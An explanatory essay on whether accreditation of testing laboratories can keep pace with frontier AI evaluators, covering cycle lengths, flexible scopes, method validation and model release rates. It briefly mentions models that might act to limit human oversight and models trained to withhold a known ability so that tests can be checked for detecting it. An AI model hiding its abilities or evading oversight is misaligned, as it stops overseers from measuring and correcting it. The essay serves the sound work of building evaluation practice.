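# Accreditation cycles and the pace of frontier AI: can evaluators' credentials stay current?

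## How laboratory accreditation works and how long each stage takes

Laboratory accreditation is formal confirmation, by an authorised body, that a laboratory is competent to carry out particular tests. Regulators, courts and buyers depend on test results they cannot check, and few of them could judge a laboratory's methods even if they visited. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods on their behalf, publishes a statement of which tests the laboratory is competent to do, and reassesses the laboratory at intervals.

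Governments and AI developers now rely on evaluators, a newer kind of tester. These organisations are independent of the developer and test AI models, usually frontier models, for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Several proposals would extend accreditation to evaluators, but an accreditation lasts for years, while frontier models and the techniques for testing them change within months. Whether the credential can stay current depends a good deal on what happens during those years and on which parts of the timetable the international rules fix.

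### Who accredits whom

Two standards govern laboratory accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories, covers impartiality, staff, equipment, the reporting of results and the validation of methods, which means showing with evidence that a test measures what it is meant to measure. ISO/IEC 17011 is the standard for the accreditation bodies that assess laboratories. Most countries have one such body. KOLAS's *Testing Laboratories* outlines South Korea's national scheme, in which KOLAS works under ISO/IEC 17011 and accredits laboratories under ISO/IEC 17025, and the laboratories' customers receive accredited test reports.

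ISO/IEC 17025 has sister standards for work other than testing, including ISO/IEC 17020 for inspection bodies and ISO/IEC 17021-1 for firms that certify a company's management system. An evaluator that runs tests on a model and reports the scores looks most like a laboratory. One that reviews a developer's safety procedures against a list of requirements looks more like an inspector or a certifier, and would probably need a different standard.

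ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017) defines accreditation as a demonstration of competence "to carry out specific conformity assessment tasks". A laboratory is therefore accredited only for a scope, the published statement of what it may do under the accreditation body's name. The standard requires a testing laboratory's scope to identify at least the materials or products tested, the characteristic tested for, and the tests or types of test, with techniques, methods and equipment where appropriate. An entry for a water laboratory might list drinking water, lead content, and the number of a published method.

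A fixed scope lists the exact tests and methods for which a laboratory is accredited, and the laboratory needs a new assessment before it adds another. Accreditation bodies can also grant a flexible scope, which lets a laboratory change or add methods within agreed limits and have the changes checked afterwards.

Under either kind of scope, accreditation is evidence that a laboratory tests properly, not that the products it tests will pass. For example, a toy tested by an accredited laboratory may still fail.

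### One cycle from application to reassessment

**Application.** The laboratory applies for a stated scope, and the accreditation body checks whether it has people able to assess that scope. This check is routine in an established field but can delay the rest of the process in a new one. When the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) moved into AI, it had eight applications while it was still writing the competence criteria for its assessment teams, according to UKAS's *Pilot accreditation update*.

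**Document review.** The assessment team reads the laboratory's procedures and records against the standard. If the documents are poor enough, the accreditation body can end the process here, but it must give its reasons in writing.

The on-site assessment opens with a meeting to confirm the plan, and the team then examines a sample of the laboratory's work. ISO requires the sample to represent the scope, take account of risk, and cover activities, people and locations. The Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Provincial Animal Hygiene Laboratory Reaccredited as a KOLAS-Accredited Testing Institution* reports that assessors in Korea look at the quality management system, the testing staff's proficiency, the equipment and the facilities. The visit also includes witnessing, in which an assessor watches staff carry out a real test. An accreditation body must justify leaving out witnessing.

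The visit ends with a second meeting, where the team reports any nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) in writing. The laboratory must then determine the extent and cause of each failure, and say what it will do about it and by when. The assessors may point out areas for improvement but must not recommend specific solutions. If the laboratory's response is inadequate, the assessors can ask for evidence or visit again.

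**Decision.** Somebody other than the assessors decides. The accreditation body then issues the scope, an effective date and, where one applies, an expiry date.

ISO/IEC 17011 gives no figure in days or months for any of the stages up to this point. Reports and decisions must come "without undue delay", and each accreditation body sets its own time limits for corrections. The assessors' own work takes fairly little time. For certification bodies with one or two certification programmes, guidance from Standards Malaysia, the country's national accreditation body, allots 1.5 to 3 assessor days to the document review and 4 to 6 to the office assessment, excluding travel. Two assessors could do this work in a working week. The rest of the wait depends on when assessors are available, how quickly the applicant fixes its nonconformities, and whether the accreditation body has assessed such work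 before.

**Surveillance.** The accreditation cycle starts at or after the accreditation decision, and the accreditation body makes partial checks during the cycle. ISO requires the body to assess a sample of the scope at least every two years and to let no more than two years pass between on-site assessments. Where a site visit makes no sense, the body may use another technique, such as a remote assessment, if it can justify the choice and the technique achieves the same objective.

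The accreditation body can also learn of changes between visits. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, restates accredited organisations' duty to report significant changes in equipment, resources or procedures at the earliest opportunity. The bulletin covers laboratories and certifiers that adopt AI tools in their own work, not those that test AI, but the duty is a general one. Such a report can lead to an additional assessment, as can a complaint. ISO/IEC 17011 allows extraordinary assessments whenever something may have affected an organisation's ability to meet the requirements.

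Before the cycle ends, the accreditation body reassesses the laboratory against every requirement of the standard and makes a new accreditation decision. ISO/IEC 17011 permits cycles of up to five years. In Germany, the reassessment is as broad as the first assessment and covers the entire scope, according to DAkkS's *Surveillance phase*. A German accreditation with no time limit continues if the reassessment is successful, while a time-limited one requires a new application. If the accreditation body finds that the laboratory has lost competence, it can cut part of the scope, suspend the accreditation temporarily or withdraw it.

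A laboratory that wants to add a test can apply for an extension of scope without waiting for the next cycle. The accreditation body chooses how to assess the addition according to its risk, and the standard contains no deadline for this stage either. For an evaluator with a fixed scope, this stage could matter more than the five-year limit, because the evaluator would need an extension each time it wanted to use a new method under its accreditation. If models change every few months and extensions take about as long, the evaluator would either test with the old method or report results from the new one without the accreditation body's name on them.

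### How much the timetable varies by country

The international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, does not require annual visits to accredited laboratories, though many laboratories have them because their national accreditation body has decided so. An accreditation body that did only the minimum the standard requires could accredit a laboratory in January 2026, visit it in January 2028 and January 2030, and complete the reassessment by January 2031. Because the visits in between cover only a sample of the laboratory's work, a particular test method might be assessed only once in that time.

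National rules are often tighter. In the United States, ANAB's *MA 5000 MS Accreditation Manual* (2022) allows a cycle of up to five years but requires office assessments and witnessed audits at least once a year. Another American body, the International Accreditation Service, uses a four-year cycle, according to a certificate it issued to a Taiwanese certification firm in April (IAS, 2026). Malaysia uses a three-year cycle.

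| Rule or accreditation body | Length of cycle | Checks during the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO) | Five years at most | Sample of scope at least every two years; site visits at most two years apart |
| ANAB, United States | Five years at most | Office assessments and witnessed audits at least yearly |
| IAS, United States | Four years | "Periodic assessments" |
| Standards Malaysia | Three years, typically | Yearly surveillance |

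The three national rows come from rules and certificates for certification bodies, and an accreditation body may use a different timetable for laboratories. The limits in the first row apply to both certification bodies and laboratories.

Accreditation bodies have noticed that these differences affect how much checking gets done. European Accreditation, the network of European accreditation bodies, published a question and answer on the issue in *Accreditation Cycle for MD17* (2018). The questioner pointed out that a rule requiring a set number of witnessed audits "per accreditation cycle" means fewer audits per year in a country with five-year cycles than in one with four-year cycles, and proposed that countries on the longer cycle witness 20% more. The International Accreditation Forum, the worldwide association that wrote the rule, settled on a standard first period of five years for witnessing,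 regardless of national cycle length.

The cycle length is also more flexible within a country than the table suggests. DAkkS sets surveillance intervals separately for each accredited activity, considering its risk, complexity and "in particular" its stability, and can shorten an interval for good reason. ANAB can grant a shorter accreditation to an organisation that needs closer monitoring. An accreditation body that thought AI testing too unstable for a two-year gap could therefore visit every six months under current international rules. It would need enough competent assessors and the money to pay them.

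### What an evaluator of frontier models does

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested frontier models since late 2023, described its work in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024). Its staff tested whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology or attack computer systems, whether models could act on their own in ways that limit human oversight, and how well developers' safeguards held. They ran large automated question sets, gave models long practical tasks, had experts probe them by hand, and compared people working with a model against people who had only tools such as internet search. The institute planned to test in tiers, starting with automated tests that would take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If those tests found something worrying, manual testing would take another week or two, and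 a full exercise with outside experts or human subjects would take several weeks.

Much of an evaluator's skill lies in elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can break into a computer by hiding a short piece of text on a practice machine for it to find. In a chat window, the model can only describe commands that a person might type. The evaluator therefore builds a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. This scaffold runs the model's commands on the practice machine, returns the output and lets the model try again, so the same model may now find the text. Elicitation also includes rewriting the instructions, allowing more computation and training the model further on similar tasks. A poor scaffold or half-hearted elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a test result reflects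 the evaluator's competence as well as the model's ability. The institute conceded that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to find the most a determined user could achieve.

### What accreditation exists for AI in December 2026

Accreditation bodies already work in AI, though mostly not on the models themselves. The best-developed scheme covers ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its use and development of AI, including leadership, risk management and operational controls. UKAS accredits certification bodies, which audit companies against the standard. These auditors check whether a company has sound arrangements for handling risk. Measuring what a model can do, such as whether it can plan a cyberattack, is a separate job that requires different people.

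UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* reports that the scheme's pilot has finished and that the ordinary operations team now handles assessments, so accounts that describe the scheme as under development are out of date. In September 2025 UKAS had seven certification bodies close to completion and 12 more in progress, with witnessed assessments under way in the UK, the United States, China and India. It accredited the first, BSI, on 17 November, about two years after the standard appeared (BSI, 2025).

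Two years is discouraging for a scheme that mostly applies familiar auditing practice to a new subject, but it is not a minimum. BSI already held accreditation for the same work from the Dutch accreditation body and has since added accreditation from ANAB. Singapore's national body opened its own programme on 17 February 2025, nine months before the first British accreditation, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*.

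Accreditation for testing AI systems themselves is rarer, and the closest example under ordinary laboratory rules is in South Korea. The Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector* reports that in 2024 the institute, already a KOLAS-accredited laboratory, extended its accreditation to cover ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification for measuring machine-learning performance. But following a published specification to measure how well a system performs is a much more settled task than evaluating whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

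Two newer schemes cover firms that test systems built on language models, and neither comes from a national accreditation body. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported in August that CREST, a non-profit body for the cybersecurity industry, had begun to accredit firms that test the security of such systems.

The other is Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the minister for digital development announced in May 2026. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) names the AI Verify Foundation, a not-for-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, as the organisation behind it. The first five firms, including PwC Singapore and the testing company Resaro, received accreditation in October, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

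Singapore's programme most closely resembles what has been proposed for frontier AI, and its timetable is far shorter than any in the table above. Under the terms in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal and show that it has kept up with changes in the field. The foundation charges no fee and can introduce new requirements at renewal. It checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and also assesses the firm's finances, track record and capacity.

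The scheme is limited to firms that test generative AI applications, the chatbots and assistants that businesses provide to customers or staff. The foundation warns that the assessment does not cover emergent risks or changes made after it. The regulator's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the launch that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system.

No country appears to accredit evaluators for testing the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. One obstacle is that an accreditation body needs an agreed standard of good testing to assess evaluators against. In its 2025 roadmap for the AI assurance industry, the British government considered accrediting firms through UKAS as one of three options. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, a summary by the accountants' professional body, gives the state of the technical standards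 as the main drawback of this option. Work has begun on one such standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore put forward in April 2026. It covers benchmarking and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI, and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* presents it as a way to make test results reproducible and comparable.

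## The case that accreditation is too slow for frontier AI

The main objection to accrediting evaluators of frontier models is that the credential would be out of date for much of its term. Suppose an accreditation body assesses an evaluator in January. The evaluator's staff show that they can run a set of written virology questions, and the scope of the accreditation lists that set. By July the newest models answer nearly all the questions correctly, so the evaluator switches to long practical tasks in which a model plans and troubleshoots experiments. The certificate still lists the question set, and nobody from the accreditation body has watched the staff run the new tasks.

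The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An accreditation certificate is evidence of competence as assessors found it on a given date.
2. The tests that matter for frontier models change within months.
3. The accreditation body's next check is a year or more away.
4. Therefore, for much of the cycle, the certificate covers work that the evaluator no longer does, or should no longer be doing.

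If a testing method stays useful for *m* months after an assessment, and assessors next check that part of the scope after *T* months, the certificate is out of date for a fraction 1 − *m*/*T* of the time. With a useful life of six months, that is half the time under yearly checks, three-quarters under the two-year gap that ISO/IEC 17011 allows, and nine-tenths if assessors do not sample the method again until a five-year reassessment. If methods last two years, yearly checks keep the certificate current. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long a testing method lasts.

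Defenders of the existing rules say a certificate need not be tied to particular methods. They argue that assessors can examine whether an evaluator can develop and validate methods, and that a flexible scope lets it use new ones immediately. They can also argue that the next check need not be a year away, since an accreditation body may visit early after a significant change. Supporters of short-lived approvals accept that certificates age and that tests change quickly, but they would shorten the interval between checks, as Singapore has done with its 12-month term. Other critics of the argument doubt that tests change so fast, because many new models are minor variants of old ones.

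### How many models appear in one cycle

Developers' release pages give a rough measure of the pace. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list 12 launches of new models in the year to 12 November 2026, counting the Fable and Mythos models, which were launched together, as one. Google's change log for the Gemini API (2026) lists ten general-purpose models between 18 November 2025 and 13 October 2026. That count excludes image, music, speech and robotics models, as well as final versions of models already available as previews.

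Many of these were cheaper or smaller models that could do no more than the developer's best model. Going by the developers' descriptions, about six of Anthropic's launches and four of Google's improved on the developer's best generally available model. The table shows what each count implies if the pace stays the same.

| Models counted | One year | Two years (longest gap between site visits) | Four-year cycle |
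|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Anthropic, top of the range | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Google, all | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Google, top of the range | 4 | 8 | 16 |

Counting releases over a shorter period can give a much higher figure. Google lists four general-purpose models for the six weeks from 21 July to 2 September 2026. At that pace, it would release about 34 models a year and more than 130 in a four-year cycle, over three times the number in the table.

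That would be a poor forecast because releases come in bursts. Google released no new general-purpose Gemini model for 77 days between March and May 2026. Anthropic went 73 days without a launch after Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but later had four launches between 1 September and 7 October. The yearly average could also be too low, since eight of Anthropic's 12 launches came in the second half of the period.

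The counts also don't match any evaluator's workload. No evaluator tests every model, but most would work with more than two developers. Evaluators may also test models that never appear on a public list. Anthropic's notes, for example, leave out Claude Mythos Preview, which the company restricted to selected users.

### Whether a new model needs a new method

The number of releases would matter little if evaluators could always test a new model in the same way as the last, and they often can. Anthropic described Claude Opus 5.5 as performing at the level of its Fable 5.1 on most work, so an evaluator with good tests for Fable 5.1 could probably reuse them. By the counts above, 12 of the 22 releases were of this kind.

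Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, provides some evidence that methods outlast models. Facchini had language models act as a venture capital investor and decide whether to fund start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit ran in September 2025 and twice more in autumn 2026. A year after the first round, none of the four models it tested was available unchanged. Providers had retired two and withdrawn another from the access route that Facchini used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The successors to the other models had the same bias, but its size and form differed.

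The 2025 results were therefore out of date, but Facchini could still learn something by running the same kind of audit on the new models. Accreditation covers a laboratory's competence to run a test, so an organisation accredited for this audit would have kept a meaningful credential even as its old reports expired. This applies only partly to tests for dangerous capabilities. Every model can complete this sort of bias test without special help, whereas a capability test can become too easy, and its result depends on how well the evaluator draws out what the model can do.

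Some releases require a new evaluation method. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was more capable than any model Anthropic had made generally available, and Anthropic launched it with a safeguard that passes queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An evaluator that sent Fable 5 questions about cyberattacks could have scored Opus 4.8's answers instead. To measure Fable 5 itself, the evaluator would have needed a version without the safeguard.

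Small technical changes can break a method too. Google says that in July 2026 it began to phase out the settings that control how random a Gemini model's answers are. In September it replaced its Antigravity agent, a model with tools for writing code and managing files, with a version whose tools took different commands. Users had 18 days before the old version shut down. An evaluator whose written procedure fixed those settings, or whose software depended on those tools, would have had to revise its method even if the danger from the models was unchanged. Google also retired Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing it and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who repeated an earlier test under the old name would have measured a different model.

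Measuring capability avoids having to decide which releases count. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of academic papers that evaluate AI, used an index from the research group Epoch AI on which the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026. The median paper was about 10 points behind the frontier, or roughly ten months of progress. At the same rate, the best models would gain about 25 points in a two-year gap between an accreditation body's visits. Testers can also fall well behind with no accreditation body involved, and slow accreditation would add to that delay.

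The argument that accreditation is too slow is weakened, but not defeated, if only new generations of models require new evaluation methods and minor variants don't. Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 and Gemini 4 eleven months later. At that pace, an accreditation body that visited every two years would miss about two new generations from Google alone, while one that visited every year would rarely be more than one behind.

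### How slowly the standards change

The standards behind accreditation are revised less often than accreditations are renewed. In March 2026 ISO published new versions of ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies, and ISO/IEC 17024, for organisations that certify people's skills. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) dates the previous versions of both to 2012. A group of more than 100 experts began work on the new inspection standard in January 2023, according to *Revision of the Standard ISO/IEC 17020*, a notice from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

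UKAS's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 transition arrangements* give inspection bodies worldwide three years after publication to move to the new version of the standard. An inspection body can therefore hold a valid accreditation under the 2012 text until March 2029, more than six years after drafting of its replacement began.

Holders of existing accreditations have up to three years to move to the new rules, but new applicants can face them much sooner. On 1 September, IAS (2026) stopped taking applications under the old standard for certifying people, about five months after the new one appeared. In Germany, the new standards must also be harmonised with EU requirements and translated, according to DAkkS's *Upcoming publication of the revised accreditation standards* (2026). DAkkS asked organisations not to apply for conversion until it had made its own announcement.

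ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory standard that would probably apply to many evaluators, has a similar history. 植松 (Uematsu, 2017), a member of the group that revised the standard, traces it to 1999 in a Japanese briefing, *ISO/IEC 17025改正の最新情報*. ISO made small changes in 2005, and a review in 2009 found no need for revision, although assessors later complained that the text was old and unclear. The revision group formed in November 2014, and the current version appeared in November 2017. The transition to the new version was extended by six months during the pandemic, according to The Big Red Guide, a fire safety trade publication, and ended on 1 June 2021, six and a half years after the revision group formed.

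Feedback on the new version was also slow. ISO's committee on conformity assessment (CASCO) surveyed users in 2018, found it was too early for detailed answers, and waited until the transition ended to ask again, according to its *User feedback survey ISO/IEC 17025*.

No revision of ISO/IEC 17025 appears to be under way. ISO confirmed the 2017 text in 2023, and *CASCO活動報告* (2026), a July report by the Japanese Standards Association on the committee responsible for the standard, does not list it among current revisions. ISO reviews its standards about every five years, so the next review would be around 2028. If the committee then decided to revise the standard and took as long as last time, laboratories would finish moving to the new text in about 2035.

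Committee members know that old standards can survive through inattention. At their April 2026 meeting, they discussed whether to keep sending national bodies background information when a standard comes up for review. JSA reports that some feared the information would steer the vote, while others thought it necessary to stop members from confirming old standards out of habit. Most wanted to continue, and the committee agreed to limit the material to objective facts such as complaints and technical problems.

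The slow pace does less harm than the dates suggest, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to validate their methods but does not prescribe particular tests. This requirement suits a test from 2026 as well as one from 2017. The 2017 revision also replaced some detailed rules with requirements about performance. Delay is a greater problem when a rule is missing. Organisations that certify people had to wait until 2026 for requirements on their own use of AI, which European Accreditation lists among the changes to ISO/IEC 17024. Delay would also be a problem for a standard that described AI tests in detail. If ISO/IEC 42119-8, the draft on benchmarking and red-teaming, named particular benchmarks or attacks, some of them could be useless before the standard's first review.

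In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a "temporal mismatch" in which "traditional standards update over years while AI capabilities transform within months". They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Their proposal concerns auditors, who would examine a developer's security and management as well as its models, but evaluators face the same difficulty.

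Brundage and colleagues still recommend an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements, and an oversight body that could revoke an auditor's credential. This is consistent with their warning because they would keep the goals of auditing stable while letting its practices change. The warning counts against standards that fix the details of testing for years, and critics cannot fairly cite it against accreditation itself.

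### The incentive to keep an old method

A fixed scope of accreditation gives evaluators a reason not to adopt better tests that their certificates don't cover, although the argument so far assumes they will. ISO/IEC 17025 (*General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories*, 2017) requires a laboratory to document the range of activities for which it meets the standard, and allows it to claim conformity only for that range.

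Suppose an evaluator has an accredited test of whether models can carry out cyberattacks, and its staff develop a better one. Until the evaluator has paid for and received an extension of scope, only the old test is accredited. If a regulator or customer insists on accredited results, the evaluator has to sell them the old test. The model's developer may also prefer the old test, particularly if the new one is better at finding dangerous abilities.

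The evaluator could run both tests and report the results side by side. This would be honest and help readers compare new results with old ones, but it would take more time. Tests that need outside experts or human subjects can already take several weeks, and a developer about to release a model may not agree to wait for two sets.

All of this is inferred from the rule, not from observing how laboratories behave. A fair test would compare how quickly accredited and unaccredited laboratories in the same field adopted a clearly better method. Even if the accredited ones were slower, the reason might be that they validated the method more carefully.

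The incentive also grows with the number of customers who require accreditation, because an evaluator working outside its accredited scope would lose more business. No such accreditation is available now, so nobody loses business by using an unaccredited test. That would change if governments made accreditation a condition of selling to them, a use Brundage and colleagues suggest for their own programme.

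A fixed scope stops an evaluator from replacing a demanding test with an easy one and presenting the result under the same accreditation. Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage developers to shop around for favourable opinions and auditors to cut corners. An accreditation body that wants evaluators to change their methods quickly therefore needs a way to check whether the new methods are better.

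## The case that existing accreditation rules can keep up

Accreditation bodies can address the problem of ageing certificates by accrediting a laboratory's ability to develop and validate methods, and leaving the list of methods to the laboratory. A laboratory that has built several good tests in one field has a skill that should outlast those tests. Assessors can examine that skill by reviewing how the laboratory introduced its last few methods. If it introduced them well, assessors have some reason to trust the next one before seeing it.

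Defenders of the existing rules argue that critics should look at how long an evaluator's staff stay good at building tests, rather than how long each test lasts. A test might last six months and the staff's skill several years. If the certificate covers that skill, a two-year gap between accreditors' visits does much less harm. Accreditors can write such a certificate by using a flexible scope.

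### What a flexible scope permits

ISO/IEC 17011 defines a flexible scope as one that lets an accredited organisation "make changes in methodology and other parameters" within the competence the accreditation body has confirmed. The accreditation body therefore still sets the limits in advance, but checks the changes afterwards.

ILAC-G18 is the main international guideline on writing accreditation scopes. It comes from the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies. ILAC's *Návod pro popis rozsahu akreditace* (2024), the Czech version of the current edition, describes four kinds of flexibility for testing laboratories. ILAC gives no AI examples, so the last column is an extrapolation.

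| What may change | Laboratory example | Possible counterpart in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Material or product tested | Cadmium in fruit products, then in vegetable products | Another model, given the same tasks |
| Characteristic measured | Cadmium in food, then other trace elements | Writing working attacks as well as finding flaws |
| Performance of the method | A different measuring range or uncertainty | Harder tasks, or more attempts at each |
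| Method | Ultrasonic tests of welds under similar standards from different bodies | A comparable set of tasks from another organisation |

ILAC excludes new measurement principles from flexible scopes, along with any new competence the accreditation body has not assessed. It expects each accreditation body to define what counts as a new competence. Accreditation bodies don't have to offer flexible scopes.

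### What the laboratory and the accreditation body must do

European accreditation bodies that offer flexible scopes must follow a document called EA-2/15, in which EA (2023), the European network, sets out what a laboratory needs. When a customer asks for something the laboratory has not done before, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory checks that the request falls within its flexible scope. It tells the customer that it cannot issue an accredited report until the new method is ready, and explains the effect on time and price.
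2. Qualified staff develop the method under a documented design process and validate it.
3. An authorised person approves the method and adds it to a list of everything the laboratory does under its flexible scope. The laboratory can now report accredited results.
4. If validation fails, the laboratory finds out why. It then corrects the method or asks the accreditation body to review the boundaries of the scope.
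5. At a later assessment, the accreditation body examines a sample of the changes, including the validation records and the training of the staff involved.

Before granting a flexible scope, the accreditation body should examine real cases where the laboratory has used this process. An earlier edition of ILAC-G18, *Guideline for the Formulation of Scopes of Accreditation for Laboratories* (2010), adds that assessors should evaluate the people authorised to develop and validate methods. Those people must set minimum quality requirements before validation starts, which makes it harder to choose a pass mark that suits the results.

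National bodies apply these rules differently. The British policy, from UKAS (2019), is fairly permissive, while the Irish one, INAB's *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024), is much stricter.

| | United Kingdom (UKAS) | Ireland (INAB) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest start | No set wait, but a new applicant may have to begin with a fixed scope | After the first successful surveillance visit, with at least six months' notice |
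| Permitted changes | Can include a new method, if the laboratory has shown competence in each key component and in method design | Range, characteristic, material, or equipment that leaves the methodology unchanged |
| Telling the accreditation body | Within a period agreed in advance | In a list submitted before each assessment visit |
| After a successful check | The laboratory can ask to move the method to its fixed scope | INAB adds the method to the fixed scope |

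They also differ on who can see the laboratory's list. INAB requires the laboratory to make it public, as did the previous edition of the European rule, EA (2019). The 2023 edition requires publication only on request, and allows a laboratory to refuse for a good reason. Evaluators might want that exception, because a developer that knows the tests can train a model to pass them. They would rarely need it, though, because the list must identify the type of test but need not reveal the tasks.

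### Validating a method that nobody else has used

A flexible scope does not lower the standard of evidence for a new method. Kramer's *Requirements in Section 7.2 "Selection, Verification and Validation of Methods"* (2023), a presentation from the American accreditation body PJLA, explains that under ISO/IEC 17025 a laboratory adopting an established method unchanged has to verify that it can achieve the required performance. If the laboratory designs its own method, modifies a standard one or uses one outside its intended scope, it has to validate the method, which usually takes more work. Most frontier evaluations would need validation, because few standard methods exist.

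ISO/IEC 17025 requires validation to be as extensive as is necessary for the method's intended use. A laboratory can test reference materials with known values, compare its results with those of another validated method or another laboratory, or vary the conditions to see whether the results hold. It must keep records of the procedure, the requirements, the results and its conclusion that the method is fit for use. When it changes a validated method, it must determine the effect of the change, and validate the method again if the change undermines the original evidence.

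Accuracy is the hardest thing for an evaluator to show. The Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for Method Verification and Validation in Testing Laboratories* (2021) requires a comparison with an independent known reference. A chemist without a reference material can add a known amount of a substance to a clean sample and see how much the method detects. Nobody knows the most a frontier model can do in a cyberattack, so an evaluator has no true value to compare its result with. The evaluator could train a model to withhold an ability it is known to have, then check whether the test reveals it. But a method that finds one hidden ability could still miss others.

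Canada also accredits method development in its own right, which is the best precedent for the profession's case. Under the Standards Council of Canada's *SCC Requirements and Guidance for the Accreditation of Laboratories* (2021), a laboratory can hold accreditation for developing methods, with the finished method as its product. It can add accreditation for non-routine testing, which is one-off work, often at short notice, for which established methods are unsuitable. Testing a new frontier model shortly before its release reasonably fits this description.

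Applicants to the Canadian programme must complete an on-site assessment and proficiency testing, in which several laboratories receive the same test task. They need a project plan for each new method and a validation plan approved in advance, and they must record the reasons for their technical decisions. The guidance also tells them to keep records of failed attempts. These requirements would suit an evaluator well, but they don't show how often laboratories that meet them produce good methods.

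### A new model, a new scaffold and a new elicitation technique

Suppose an evaluator is accredited to measure the cyber capabilities of AI agents. Its accredited test measures the share of practice attacks a model completes on an isolated network. The accreditation has a flexible scope, so the evaluator can change the models, the tasks and the details of the method. During the accreditation assessment, assessors watched the staff run a model in a scaffold that let it type commands. To get the model's best performance, the staff rewrote its instructions and allowed it repeated attempts.

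An evaluator can test a newly released model without prior assessment. The model is the item tested, like the vegetables in ILAC's cadmium example. The evaluator's staff still have to confirm that the method works, for instance by checking that no safeguard sends their queries to a weaker model. If the new model completes every task, its score is only a lower limit on its ability, and the staff need harder tasks. Once they have validated those tasks, a flexible scope can cover them as an extension of the measuring range.

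The evaluator then replaces its scaffold. If the new one offers the same tools and a better memory, the change resembles an equipment upgrade. Canadian guidance calls only for verification when a laboratory changes the equipment in a validated method, so this would probably fit the existing rules too.

A scaffold that divides the work among several copies of the model is harder to classify. It might raise scores sharply, so the evaluator would have to validate the method again, but whether it also needs prior assessment depends on the accreditation body. INAB counts everything from sample preparation to detection as part of a "technique", and requires an extension of scope for a significant change to any part. It also excludes a switch from manual to automated testing from flexible scope, even if the underlying technique stays the same. In *Accredited and Adaptive*, a presentation for PJLA,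 Anastasopoulos (2025) gives a switch from manual to automated calibration as an example of what a flexible scope can cover. Calibration is a different activity from testing, but the contrast suggests that one accreditation body might let the evaluator use the new scaffold immediately while another required an assessment first.

Finally, the staff adopt a new elicitation technique, training each model further on similar tasks before testing it. This change needs prior assessment because the assessors have never seen the staff train a model, and training takes different skills, more computing power and deeper access to the model. UKAS does not let a flexible scope cover a new activity if the laboratory has not shown competence in the activity's key components, and gives a new analytical technique as an example. The evaluator could still use the technique while it waited for an extension to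 its scope, but could not report the results as accredited.

Other elicitation techniques fit more easily within the existing rules. Staff could use better-written instructions without prior assessment, because the assessors have already examined their skill at writing them. The rules are unclear about using a second AI model to search automatically for instructions that raise the score. This model does the same job as a person rewriting instructions, but staff would need to recognise when its instructions gave away part of the answer.

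These cases are hard to settle because the rules rely on a measurement principle, the physical, chemical or biological phenomenon behind a measurement. One example is the absorption of light by atoms, which chemists use to measure metals in food. AI evaluation has no agreed equivalent. If the principle is counting completed tasks, it covers almost any scaffold or elicitation technique. But if each elicitation technique is a separate principle, the evaluator can change little except the model and the tasks.

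An accreditation body could instead ask whether a change requires a skill it has not yet assessed in the evaluator's staff. Evaluators could then test new models and use most new scaffolds without a new assessment, but their accreditation would not cover further training of a model until assessors had watched them do it. This rule is close to what ILAC and UKAS already require, so it would not need a new international standard.

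### Updating a scope by signed declaration

The National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP), part of the US standards agency NIST, has found a faster way to update laboratories' scopes when the government changes the requirements. NVLAP accredits laboratories that test health-record software for a federal certification scheme. The government published four sets of changes to the scheme's rules between January 2024 and August 2025, and laboratories needed these added to their scopes.

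NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-165-2026* (2026), issued in April, lets an accredited laboratory request the update by email. The laboratory sends a signed declaration that it has implemented the new requirements, along with supporting documents and a current list of key staff, including everyone authorised to do the testing. NVLAP reviews the documents and asks for anything missing. Assessors examine the testing at the next on-site visit.

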